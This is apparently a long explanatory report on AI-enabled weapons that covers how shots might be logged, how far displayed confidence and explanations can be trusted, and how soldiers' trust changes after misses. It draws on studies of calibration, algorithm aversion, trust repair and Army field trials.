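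A single log entry can't show how strongly an operator's approval indicates that a recommendation is correct, but data from many decisions can. During exercises, a service could insert recommendations it knows are wrong. If operators approve 98 per cent of the correct recommendations and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a recommendation is correct by 9.8. If they approve 90 per cent of the wrong ones, it multiplies the odds by only 1.09, so the human check adds almost nothing.

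Recording the operator's attention would help only a little. Under Regulation 157, a driver can count as attentive by looking mainly at the road ahead, even without understanding what is happening there. The regulation also provides for a separate entry when the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input. A weapon's log should likewise record the operator's command separately from its effect. If an operator pressed "abort" and the munition flew on because the link had failed, a log of the munition's actions alone would make it look as if the operator had consented.

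*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that black-box decisions can obscure human accountability. A record that shows only who approved a decision can make this worse, because it attaches a person's name to a decision they may have had no means of assessing.

### Who can read the log

After a miss, the crew has the weapon and remembers the circumstances. The service may have radar tracks or film from another drone, which show what the target did. The manufacturer has the software and the engineers who can replay it. Usually none of the three can reconstruct the shot alone, and each has reasons to withhold what it has.

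The service's main reason is secrecy, because a log can reveal where a unit was, how it fights and in which conditions its weapon fails. An enemy who captured a sight and read its log might learn that the lock tends to slip against trees at dusk. Encryption can prevent this if the sight holds only the encryption key and the service keeps the decryption key, but then the crew can't read the log either. A short summary on the display, with the range, the time of any lock change and the software version, would give the crew some information while revealing little to an enemy.

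Manufacturers worry that logs could reveal trade secrets or make them liable by showing that a failure was their fault. If only the manufacturer can decode the logs, it controls the evidence in disputes about its own liability. If it released only the logs that pointed to user error, every published log would be of a user error, however often the software had failed. A contract could prevent this by requiring that all logs go to an independent examiner before anyone knows what they contain.

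Crews have their own reason not to want a log, because it may record their mistakes. Under Regulation 157, a car cannot enter automated mode unless its recorder works. The same rule for a rifle sight could leave a soldier without fire control during an attack because a memory card was full. A safer rule would let the sight keep working, warn the soldier that it is not recording, and log the gap. The service could then see whether one unit's recorders fail suspiciously often.

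The civil rules favour access to recorded data and include ways to remove sensitive details. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance under which anyone entitled to the data can retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard, and the vehicle's display shows when the automated feature was on. UN Regulation 160, published on EUR-Lex, leaves location, driver, date and time out of the data from car crash recorders. Where national law requires it, Regulation 157 replaces the time of day with the number of seconds before or after the crash trigger.

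An armed service could send the manufacturer camera frames timed relative to the shot, with the weapon's position removed. These are enough to replay the tracker's lock on the target, although a recognisable skyline can still reveal the location. Removing the date, time and place also hides some causes of a miss. For example, if the tracker fails when the sun is low, an engineer without those details may not notice the pattern across 50 misses.

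People whom a weapon has wrongly struck normally hold none of the log. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the weapons-law campaign group Article 36, points out that civil rules already require automated data processing to be explained to people it has harmed, and argues for a comparable requirement for autonomy in weapons. Such an explanation would need data that the service and the manufacturer both have reasons to withhold.

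## Can the weapon explain its own actions?

An engineer may need days to explain a miss from a log, but an operator would rather see an explanation on the display before deciding whether to fire again. Explainable AI is software that gives people such explanations. On a weapon, the explanation can be a status message, a confidence value, a highlighted part of the picture or a reason in words.

### What a display can show, and how it can mislead

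The software displays a status message such as "ready" or "lock" after a simple check, such as whether a sensor responds or whether the tracker's match score is above a threshold. The message is usually accurate, but operators can read too much into it. For instance, "lock" looks the same after the tracker has jumped from the target to a bird.

A confidence value usually starts as a set of raw scores, one for each kind of object the software knows. Suppose a neural network gives "drone" a score of 2.0 and "bird" a score of 0.6. A standard formula called softmax turns these into percentages:

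e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.6) = 80 per cent for "drone"

If training had made both scores twice as large, the display would show 94 per cent, but the software would make the same choice. The percentages also have to add up to 100 across the kinds of object the designers included. If those are only drones and birds, the software has to split the 100 per cent between them even when the object is a balloon.

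A program can identify the parts of a picture that mattered by covering one small patch at a time and measuring how far the score for "drone" falls. It then colours the patches that lowered the score most when covered. Other methods calculate the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. The resulting heat map shows which parts of the picture affected the score, but not how the software used them. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a heat map of the evidence for a Siberian husky was almost the same as a map of the evidence for a flute in the same picture. A coloured patch over a distant speck may likewise reassure a soldier that the sight has recognised a drone, even though the map for "bird" would cover the same speck.

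Explanations in words are most dependable when the weapon uses hand-written rules, because the program can list the rules it applied. An air-defence display could state that a track counts as hostile because it is fast, is descending and has not answered the IFF question. The operator still has to check whether the measured speed is right. A neural network contains no such list, but designers can train a second, simpler program to imitate the network's answers and display that program's rules. Even if the two agree in 95 per cent of tests, they may reach the same answer from different features, and the other 5 per cent may well include the unusual scenes in which weapons miss.

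An explanation is easier to check if it includes the underlying data. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a simulated system that looked for ground troops in satellite data. Participants who chose to review a classification saw three pieces of the data and the system's stated confidence, so they could compare the two.

### When 80 per cent means 80 per cent

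A confidence value is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so 80 per cent of the identifications displayed at 80 per cent should be correct. Suppose a sight displays 80 per cent on 50 identifications and gets 30 right. A calibrated sight would get about 40 right. This sight was right 60 per cent of the time, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated sight would get 30 or fewer right about once in 1,000 such series. The size of the gap is less certain, because 30 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy from 45 to 74 per cent.

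The manufacturer could correct the sight's average confidence by dividing the raw scores behind the percentages by a constant. With two kinds of object, dividing by about 3.4 turns 80 per cent into 60. But the error may depend on the scene. If the sight was right on 24 of 30 identifications against open sky and on 6 of 20 against trees, a display of 80 per cent was accurate against the sky but 50 points too high against trees. The corrected display of 60 per cent would be 20 points too low against the sky and still 30 points too high against trees.

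A value can also be calibrated without being useful. If 60 per cent of the objects in an area are drones, software that displays "drone, 60 per cent" for every object is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use it to distinguish the drones from the other objects.

A confidence value for an identification measures how likely the identification is to be correct, not how likely a shot is to hit. If a calibrated sight shows 80 per cent confidence that a target is a drone, and shots at correctly identified drones hit 67.5 per cent of the time, the chance of hitting a drone is 54 per cent. A soldier who reads the displayed figure as the chance of a hit will be disappointed by the weapon even when it works as designed.

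People also make a more basic mistake with probabilities. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* describes a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that gives a group of three men a 59 per cent chance of being hostile. Some soldiers would treat this as a coin toss and others as a near certainty, although 41 of every 100 such groups would not be hostile. The article, by a US military pilot and a data engineer, recommends teaching soldiers basic probability. Otherwise, it warns, they will either leave the decision to the model or discount the model when the predicted outcome does not occur.

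A single wrong identification is weak evidence of overconfidence if the display showed 80 per cent. A calibrated sight gets one in five of these identifications wrong and the overconfident sight described above gets two in five wrong, so the error only doubles the odds that the sight is overconfident. An error at 99 per cent is stronger evidence. A calibrated sight gets one in 100 of these identifications wrong, whereas a sight that is right only 80 per cent of the time when it shows 99 per cent gets 20 in 100 wrong, so the error multiplies the odds by 20. Crews should therefore take particular care to report errors the software made with high confidence.

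Displayed confidence also affects what people do. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 participants a target-detection task and an imperfect aid. The aid was either an "expert" or a "novice", and its displayed confidence was 75, 50 or 25 per cent. Participants were more willing to follow the expert aid when its displayed confidence was high. An inflated confidence figure can lead a soldier to follow advice that deserves less weight.

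### What soldiers asked for

Researchers at Picatinny Arsenal, the US Army's weapons development centre in New Jersey, asked soldiers what they would want from AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected answers between December 2023 and September 2024, partly online and partly in person after exercises. Most respondents were American. There were four questionnaires:

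| Subject | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Opinions on lethal autonomous weapons, in the soldiers' own words | 88 |
| Agreement with statements about robots on the battlefield | 140 |
| AI confidence required before acting against a person, a four-legged robot or a vehicle | 22 |
| AI confidence required under strict and permissive rules for opening fire (a pilot) | 10 |

Soldiers wanted the weapon to show its status, its output and how it had reached that output. They also wanted to know how it told friend from foe, how often it had succeeded and failed in similar missions, and at what ranges it was safe and effective. Those who would decide on its use asked for direct experience with it in varied and adverse conditions. After that, they most valued accounts from soldiers with such experience, and they also wanted test results from third parties with no stake in the outcome.

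Much of this list concerns the weapon's record, which no display can produce from a single shot. Mezzacappa and colleagues recommend building databases of this information for commanders and operators. They also found that soldiers judge the weapon as a whole, including its weight, battery life and resistance to malfunction, rather than judging the AI separately.

On average, soldiers required the AI to report 70 to 80 per cent confidence before they would act, and they set the minimum at 60 per cent. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution about these thresholds because so few people answered. They also admit that some questions were hard to read and that many answers were speculation about systems the soldiers had never used.

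The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the soldiers' written comments. The soldiers asked for at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly forces and civilians, yet a calibrated system that reports 75 per cent confidence is wrong one time in four. They may have expected to make further checks themselves, or they may have given the percentages little thought. With the overconfident sight from the earlier example, a soldier whose threshold was 80 per cent would act on identifications that were right only 60 per cent of the time.

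### Does it help to tell people how reliable an aid is?

The soldiers' request for past success rates has some experimental support. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studied an aid that helps a soldier recognise friendly troops. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. As with IFF on aircraft, the lack of an answer does not prove the target is hostile. Twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at simulated targets, with and without such an aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants how reliable it was.

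To measure whether people relied on the aid by the right amount, the researchers compared each participant's threshold for shooting, which they estimated from hits and false alarms, with the best possible one. Suppose that 80 per cent of the targets that give no answer are hostile, and that shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. The participant should then shoot unless what they can see favours "friend" by more than 4 to 1. If only 60 per cent are hostile, evidence of 1.5 to 1 in favour of "friend" is enough to hold fire. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the participant in the 80 per cent case should shoot only when what they can see favours "hostile" by at least 2.5 to 1.

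*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a Canadian defence research report, summarises the results. Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves. Those who knew the true figure trusted the aid and relied on it more appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not strongly correlated. Bryant concludes that trust links the two. That is plausible, but correlations among 24 people are imprecise.

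In a second experiment, the team changed how users activated the aid and how it gave its answer. This affected trust but generally not reliance, so a questionnaire about a mock-up may poorly predict how soldiers will use the finished device. A third experiment tested ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants distinguished targets better when a symbol faded as reliability fell, and relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the target's identity and the aid's reliability instead of showing them separately.

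Later simulator tests in Toronto used a rifle sight that drew yellow boxes around some possible targets. The researchers told soldiers beforehand how reliable the boxes were, usually between 50 and 100 per cent, and which kind of target the software tended to favour. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, soldiers who knew about this tendency were more likely to identify targets as the kind the software favoured. They also detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever kind it favoured. Telling soldiers about the tendency therefore moved their judgement closer to the software's, which helps only if the software favours the right kind of target for the situation.

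A larger experiment found a clearer limit. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people from a university community search sonar images for naval mines, which were present in half of the images. An automated aid marked suspected mines and was right on 83 of every 100 images. It had two settings, which divided the other 17 differently between false alarms and missed mines. The researchers told one group about the false-alarm rate of each setting and told the other group nothing.

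| Setting | Images the aid marked | Marked images with a mine | Images it left unmarked | Unmarked images with a mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false alarms | 45 | 39 (87%) | 55 | 11 (20%) |
| Many false alarms | 57 | 45 (79%) | 43 | 5 (12%) |

Both settings could truthfully be labelled "83 per cent reliable", although a mark was more trustworthy in one and the absence of a mark was more trustworthy in the other. A soldier who asks for a success rate should therefore ask how often a mark is correct and how often the absence of a mark is correct.

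The informed group trusted the aid more. Its members were about equally ready to report a mine under both settings, which was reasonable because mines were equally common throughout. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. Knowing the aid's error rates did not show participants which of its marks were wrong, and disclosure did not make them better at distinguishing mines from other objects. With the aid, participants were right on 81 or 82 per cent of the images, compared with 84 per cent in a later block without it.

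### Must a weapon be explainable?

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both treat explainability as a factor in using AI-enabled weapons responsibly. Others argue that armed forces should not put unexplainable AI in weapons, partly because the laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to limit harm to civilians. An operator who cannot tell why the software chose a target may not be able to stop a mistake in time. If the attack goes wrong, investigators also need to find out how the decision came about and who was responsible.

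Wood, a philosopher, accepts that explanations help the engineers who design a weapon or look for its faults, but doubts that they help much in combat. Many autonomous weapons contain little or no AI. The operator of a missile that homes in on radar signals needs to know when the missile will work, and can learn this in training without knowing how it processes the signal. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the attack. Explanations written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might meet.

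When somebody does supervise the weapon, Wood argues, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, while a full one may take too long to read and require the training of a computer scientist. Explanations could even make things worse if an army treats them as a "check box" for permissible use, or assumes that anyone who can read them can operate any similar weapon. These are mainly arguments against relying on explanations alone. Experiments would be needed to show whether a short, well-tested display helps a trained crew.

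*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that, instead of relying on explanations, people work with opaque systems as handlers work with military dogs. A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning, but learns from long experience when the dog is likely to misbehave. The handler of an AI system would start working with the system while engineers were still training it, see what data they used and what mistakes it made, and try to trick or "break" it. In the field, the handler would decide when conditions were safe enough to use it and would bear responsibility for the result. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

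This resembles what the Picatinny respondents wanted when they asked for direct experience in adverse conditions. But people learn about reliability from experience only if they see enough failures and recognise them. A handler who watches 100 locks has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing a fault that affects one lock in 200. Handlers who deliberately try to break the system should be more likely to see its faults. The participants in the Canadian experiment judged the aid's reliability badly, but they had no such training, so their results neither support nor refute the proposal. There may be little other evidence, because defence research has favoured building in explainability over studying trust between people and machines, according to *Trusted Partners*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

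Wood also discusses the limits of the comparison with dogs. An error in shared software can affect every machine that runs it, whereas a dog's mistake is usually limited to that dog. Handlers may also become too attached to a machine they are supposed to sacrifice. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program, which can move to a new drone when the old one is destroyed. Cost is another obstacle. An army could perhaps train a few hundred drone specialists this way, but it could hardly involve every infantry soldier with a rifle sight in developing the software.

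### One miss in front of trees

Suppose a soldier at dusk locks a sight on to a drone 200 metres away in front of trees. The rifle fires and misses. The display showed "lock", "drone, 80 per cent" and a coloured patch over the speck. From this, the soldier cannot tell whether the lock jumped to a bird, the range was wrong, the speed estimate was poor or the drone turned late.

An explanation that included the aim calculation would help more. If the display gave the range as 300 metres, the soldier could see that the laser had probably measured the distance to something behind the drone. But if it gave the drone's speed as 13.5 metres per second instead of 15, the soldier would hardly notice, although that error alone could cause the miss. No explanation given at the moment of firing can cover what the drone did while the bullet was in flight. A rule that weapons must give the operator an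 explanation would therefore expose some large errors but leave many misses unexplained. It would achieve more to require that somebody be able to explain the miss later, though that depends on the log.

In Wood's view, the soldier can leave the cause to the engineers and needs to know only whether the sight works in these conditions. That may be enough to decide whether to fire again at a target in front of trees at dusk, if training covered such scenes. It helps less after a miss at noon under an open sky, which training would have given the soldier no reason to expect.

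A handler's experience changes their estimate of the chance of a fault before the shot. In the earlier example of 1,000 shots, control was wrong in 10 per cent of them, and a miss raised the chance of a fault to 23 per cent. A handler who has spent evenings trying to make the sight fail may know that control is wrong in 40 per cent of shots at dusk in front of trees. If the hit rates are otherwise the same as in that example, a miss there raises the chance of a fault to 64 per cent, and it is sensible to wait until the drone is against the sky. After a software update, the 40 per cent figure may no longer hold, and the handler has to repeat the tests.

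## How do unexplained misses change an operator's trust?

Few soldiers will train with a weapon as a handler trains with a dog. Most will judge it by the hits and misses they see, usually without learning why it missed. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) examined how people form such judgements in three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and decided with the help of an automated aid whether each showed a camouflaged soldier.

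At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students who knew a reason trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

An explanation can restore trust without making the aid any better. It should restore trust only if it helps the operator predict the next error. Suppose a sight identifies 90 per cent of objects correctly against open sky and 50 per cent in front of trees, and three-quarters of the objects appear against the sky. The sight is then right 80 per cent of the time. A soldier who learns that trees cause the errors can rely on the sight against the sky and check by eye in front of trees. If the soldier learns only that "the software sometimes confuses similar shapes", the errors seem less strange, but the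 soldier cannot tell which identifications to doubt, and the sight is still wrong one time in five.

### How much trust one miss should cost

Some loss of trust after a miss is justified. In the earlier example, one weapon in 20 has a fault that lowers its hit rate from 90 to 60 per cent. Before the first shot, the operator should put the chance of a hit at 88.5 per cent. That estimate should fall to 85 per cent after one miss and to 76 per cent after two in a row.

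Whether a soldier should stop using the weapon also depends on the alternative. If an unaided rifle hits a small drone 10 per cent of the time, even a sight known to have this fault hits six times as often. The soldier should keep using it while somebody looks for the fault, unless the fault could also endanger friendly troops.

### Giving up a better method

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often give up the better forecasting method. In five studies, participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. Three studies used forecasts of business students' performance, based on their applications. The other two used forecasts of how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. In four of the studies, participants first saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, how accurate the human forecasts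 were, both, or neither. They then chose which forecasts would determine their bonus.

In the largest study, with 1,036 participants, the model's forecasts were wrong by an average of 4.3 places in the ranking and the participants' own by 8.3. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the original data, gives the choices in each group:

| Forecasts the participants had seen | Participants | Chose the model |
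|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 145 (54%) |
| Their own | 261 | 157 (60%) |
| The model's | 253 | 111 (44%) |
| Both | 255 | 106 (42%) |

Overall, 57 per cent of those who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 43 per cent of those who had. Seeing the model err therefore reduced the share who chose it by about 14 percentage points (95 per cent interval 8 to 21). This cost participants money, because the model's forecasts would have earned an average of 49 cents and their own only 30.

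Across the five studies, participants who saw both the model and the human forecaster were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83 per cent of them had watched it do better. Many participants also preferred the human forecaster when they had equal confidence in both.

In all four studies that tested it, participants became less confident in the model after seeing its errors. Their confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own errors in any of the three studies that measured this. In the remaining study, the human forecaster was someone else, and participants' confidence in that person fell.

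Participants in these experiments saw the correct answer after each forecast, so they knew how large the error was and who had made it, whereas a soldier who misses a drone knows neither. Their choice was also all or nothing, but a soldier can use the sight for one target and unlock it for the next. Even after seeing the errors, more than four in ten participants chose the model, so an operator who sees a weapon miss won't necessarily abandon it.

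### When people forgive an algorithm

In many experiments, people make an estimate, receive advice and may then revise their answer. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a conference abstract, reports that most of these studies find either no difference between human and algorithmic advice or a preference for the algorithm. The abstract attributes aversion to people seeing an algorithm err after expecting too much of it. If that is right, a soldier promised a "guaranteed hit" is likely to lose more trust after the first miss than one given a realistic hit rate.

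People also tend to assume that an algorithm, unlike a person, cannot learn from its mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found this in seven preregistered studies and identified a way to reduce people's aversion to algorithms, which is to emphasise that an algorithm can learn. They call the assumption often faulty, but it may be correct for a weapon. A rifle sight whose software stays fixed between updates will repeat an error in the same scene until someone changes the program. Telling its users that "the AI learns" would give them a reason to trust it again before it had improved.

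Familiarity with a method also affects how people judge its errors. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies in which 1,199 people judged errors they had read about. In the first study, either an admissions officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 college applicants who would not graduate. The researchers also told participants which was the usual method. Participants rated how serious and worrying the error was, from 1 to 6.

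| Usual method | Error by the algorithm | Error by the officer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

The difference shrank by more than half when the algorithm was the usual method, mainly because participants judged the officer more harshly; they were hardly any more lenient towards the algorithm. If soldiers react similarly, making a smart sight standard issue might lead them to blame the shooter more for a miss without blaming the sight much less. This is a guess, because college admissions have little in common with shooting at drones.

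More noticeable errors do not always reduce trust. In the sonar experiment described earlier, participants trusted the aid about equally on both settings. Knocton and colleagues had expected less trust on the setting with many false alarms, because a false alarm may be more noticeable than a missed mine. The aid's overall accuracy was the same on both settings, so participants may have responded to that accuracy rather than to the type of error.

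### Apologies and excuses

Trust can partly recover after a failure. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust in a construction robot during two tasks. Average trust was 65.3 after participants read a short document about the robot. It rose to 76.5 when the robot delivered material successfully and fell to 57.0 when it failed. The robot then displayed a sad face and apologised, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. In the other task, trust recovered 38 per cent of the loss after a failure and an apology, ending at 61.0.

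The failure lowered trust by 19.5 points, more than the 11.2 points the success had added. This kind of asymmetry can be correct for a weapon, though people often treat it as a bias. In the earlier example, for instance, one miss outweighed three hits.

Unlike an explanation, an apology gives the operator no new information about the fault, so it can't help them predict the next shot. Kox and colleagues (2021) studied explanations and expressions of regret as ways for an artificial teammate to repair trust in a military scenario.

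Other work on trust repair has had mixed results. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations, which found that none was consistently the most effective. It also describes an experiment in which a robot failed repeatedly and none of the four restored trust to its earlier level. But because the robot kept making errors, trust may have had too little time to recover, and participants had good reason to stay wary.

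In a robot navigation task that the same paper describes, the most effective explanation blamed the failure on external factors, and the least effective blamed it on the robot's integrity. This result is troubling for weapons because a manufacturer can blame a miss on an external factor such as enemy jamming, and the crew often cannot check whether that is true. If the real cause is a software error, the crew will trust the weapon again while the error remains.

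### Soldiers with armed robots

Students and online volunteers risk a few dollars when an algorithm makes a mistake. Researchers at Picatinny Arsenal wanted to measure trust among people who might depend on an armed robot in battle. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng et al., 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers in total, most of them infantry.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
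|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned attacks with no robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed quadruped |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried out systems over three weeks, by day and night, with simulated munitions |
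| Engineering event | 23 | Used an armed quadruped and AI mission planning in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or trained with an armed quadruped (6) |

The live-fire event came closest to testing how misses change trust. The researchers assigned the 18 drone users to three groups, which used the drone with different levels of success. The soldiers answered questions about trust before training, after training and after using the drone. A comparison of the groups could have shown how much each level of failure lowered trust, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken.

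The quadruped, a four-legged robot carrying a gun, also malfunctioned. Only four of its six users zeroed the weapon and completed a round of practice, and the planned live fire at targets did not take place. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones "an important data point" on trust. But their overview gives no trust scores from any of the events, so it does not show how far trust fell or whether it recovered.

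The questionnaire asked soldiers, for example, whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. Mezzacappa and colleagues found four groups of questions that soldiers tended to answer alike. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but the answers ran opposite to what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

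Separating whether a weapon works from whether it is dangerous to its users may still be useful. A drone that flies past its target is a poor weapon, while a gun that swings towards its own crew, as at Lohatla, is a threat to them. Soldiers care about both. In conference slides on the same research, *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, Mezzacappa (2025) quotes the plea "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". An unexplained miss might lower a soldier's confidence that the weapon works but not their confidence that it is safe, and a single trust score would not distinguish the two.

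### Good scores and low trust at Fort Carson

In 2020 the US Army tested armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, with soldiers controlling them from inside a crewed armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of four crews, each with seven live-fire engagements. The crews scored at least 70 out of 100, the qualifying mark, in 23 of the 28 engagements. The least experienced crew had four of the five failures, because it was slow to identify and engage targets.

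The same soldiers did not trust the vehicles much. On a 1-to-7 scale, the operators rated the robotic vehicle's trustworthiness 1.6 on average and the gunners rated it 3.5, both below the neutral score of 4. On a separate 0-to-100 scale, the operators' trust in the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings averaged 26, and the gunners' averaged 51. Only eight soldiers served in these two roles, and their ratings varied widely, so the difference between operators and gunners is uncertain.

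The soldiers also did many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology, despite substantial training. This helps explain how good scores and low trust could occur together. The scores measured the combined performance of the crew and the machine, so a crew that distrusts the machine can still score well by doing its work by hand. A commander who saw only the scores might conclude that they showed the automation worked.

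In discussions after the exercises, soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the novelty of the systems and a possible lack of transparency when the systems failed lowered some soldiers' trust. But the trial did not compare explained failures with unexplained ones. The vehicles were also at an early stage of development and had a speed limit in autonomous mode, which gave soldiers a reason to drive manually even if they trusted the software.

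Distrust may spread from one soldier to another. The gunners considered the vehicle's autonomous driving problematic even though they did not use it themselves, and Brewer and colleagues think the operators may have influenced them. If so, an unexplained miss can reduce the trust of soldiers who never saw it, and explaining the miss only to the shooter will not restore the other soldiers' trust.

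Heidi Segars and Ericka Rovira describe a larger field study, with 357 cadets at West Point, in an article for the academy's Modern War Institute. The cadets could take Spot, an unarmed four-legged robot, on a training mission. A researcher steered it by remote control so that it appeared to carry out spoken orders by itself. Some platoons on a raid left Spot behind from the start, while others sent it ahead to scout and gradually came to rely on it. On a longer march through thick woods, Spot was noisy, slower than the cadets and poor at crossing rough ground, and the cadets abandoned it after a few bad experiences.

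However, the cadets knew what was wrong with the robot. It couldn't keep up, so leaving it behind was sensible. Their decision is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a failure nobody could explain.

### What officers say they would trust

Researchers have also asked officers about weapons they have not used. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College describes two such surveys for the Modern War Institute. In October 2023, nearly 100 senior officers at two war colleges each read nine scenarios about an imaginary AI-enhanced technology and rated their trust in it. Researchers varied the technology's features at random to estimate how much each one affected the officers' trust.

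In a survey, senior officers trusted the technology more when it was not lethal, when a human supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also trusted it more when it protected both civilians and their own forces, and when its use complied with international law. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. Nearly 500 officer cadets who took the same survey in November trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept misidentifications, especially when the technology contributed most to the mission.

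Lushenko concludes that trust is "hard to gain and easy to lose", but the surveys measured only the trust people start with, since no respondent watched the technology fail. The senior officers were also a convenience sample and may not represent the wider force. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one error in 20 strikes, so an officer who would accept that accuracy should not lose faith in the system over the first error.

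### What operators do after a miss

A fall in trust matters mainly because of what the operator does next. The evidence differs a good deal between the possible responses.

| Response | Example | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse | A soldier unlocks the sight and fires at will | Choice of a worse forecaster; cadets leaving a robot behind; crews doing tasks manually |
| Extra checking | A soldier studies the box for longer before each shot | Not measured after a weapon's miss |
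| Extra shots | A crew sends two drones at a target instead of one | Not measured |
| Self-blame | A shooter decides that poor aim caused the miss | Only indirectly, as confidence in one's own forecasts |
| Blame of the machine | A shooter reports the sight as faulty | Ratings of errors in written scenarios |

The evidence is by far the strongest for disuse, although none of it comes from soldiers whose own weapon had just missed for no apparent reason. People also commonly do the opposite and keep following a machine that is wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes simulations in which random advice from a robot reduced people's accuracy by about 20 per cent.

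Extra checking could be the best response if the soldier has time and knows what to check. It would reveal that the weapon had locked onto a bird, but not that its speed estimate was wrong. A drone approaching at 15 metres per second comes 30 metres closer during a two-second check.

A crew that loses trust in a weapon after a few unlucky misses may fire more munitions than it needs. Suppose the crew wants at least a 95 per cent chance of hitting a target. If each munition hits 90 per cent of the time, two are enough. If the misses convince the crew that the figure is only 60 per cent, it will send four, and its stock will last half as long. When the misses share a cause such as jamming, the extra munitions may all miss as well.

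Operators can overlook the real cause of a miss by wrongly blaming either themselves or the machine. A shooter who wrongly takes the blame will practise more and not report the sight, so nobody will look for the fault. If the shooter wrongly blames the sight, they may send a working one for repair and keep making the same aiming mistake. The forecasting studies suggest that people lose confidence in a machine more readily than in themselves, but their participants knew who had made each error. The submarine captains of 1942 could not tell whether they or their torpedoes were at fault, and the Bureau of Ordnance was blaming the captains.

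A service could measure several of these responses from logs it needs anyway. It could compare each shooter's behavior before and after a miss, using the time between lock and trigger pull, the rounds fired per target and the share of shots taken with the sight unlocked. It would have to compare similar targets, because a soldier who has just missed often faces a drone that is now much closer. The logs would not show whom the shooter blamed, so someone would have to ask, preferably before the shooter hears what the engineers found.

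Researchers have very little evidence on whether unexplained misses cause lasting distress. Neither the Fort Carson trial nor the Picatinny programme measured distress, and the laboratory sessions of Dietvorst and colleagues took about 20 minutes. A soldier whose shot missed just before a drone killed a friend may well wonder for years whether the sight was at fault, and never find out. It seems plausible that an explanation would help, but it could also make the distress worse if it showed that the soldier had locked on to the wrong object. To test this, researchers would have to follow soldiers for months or years after such events and compare those who learned the cause with those who did not. Even then, they would struggle to separate the effect of not knowing from the effect of the death.

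## Why do operators keep relying on a system that is wrong?

Soldiers may abandon a weapon after seeing it miss, but crews have also followed a system that was wrong and fired on their own side's aircraft. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

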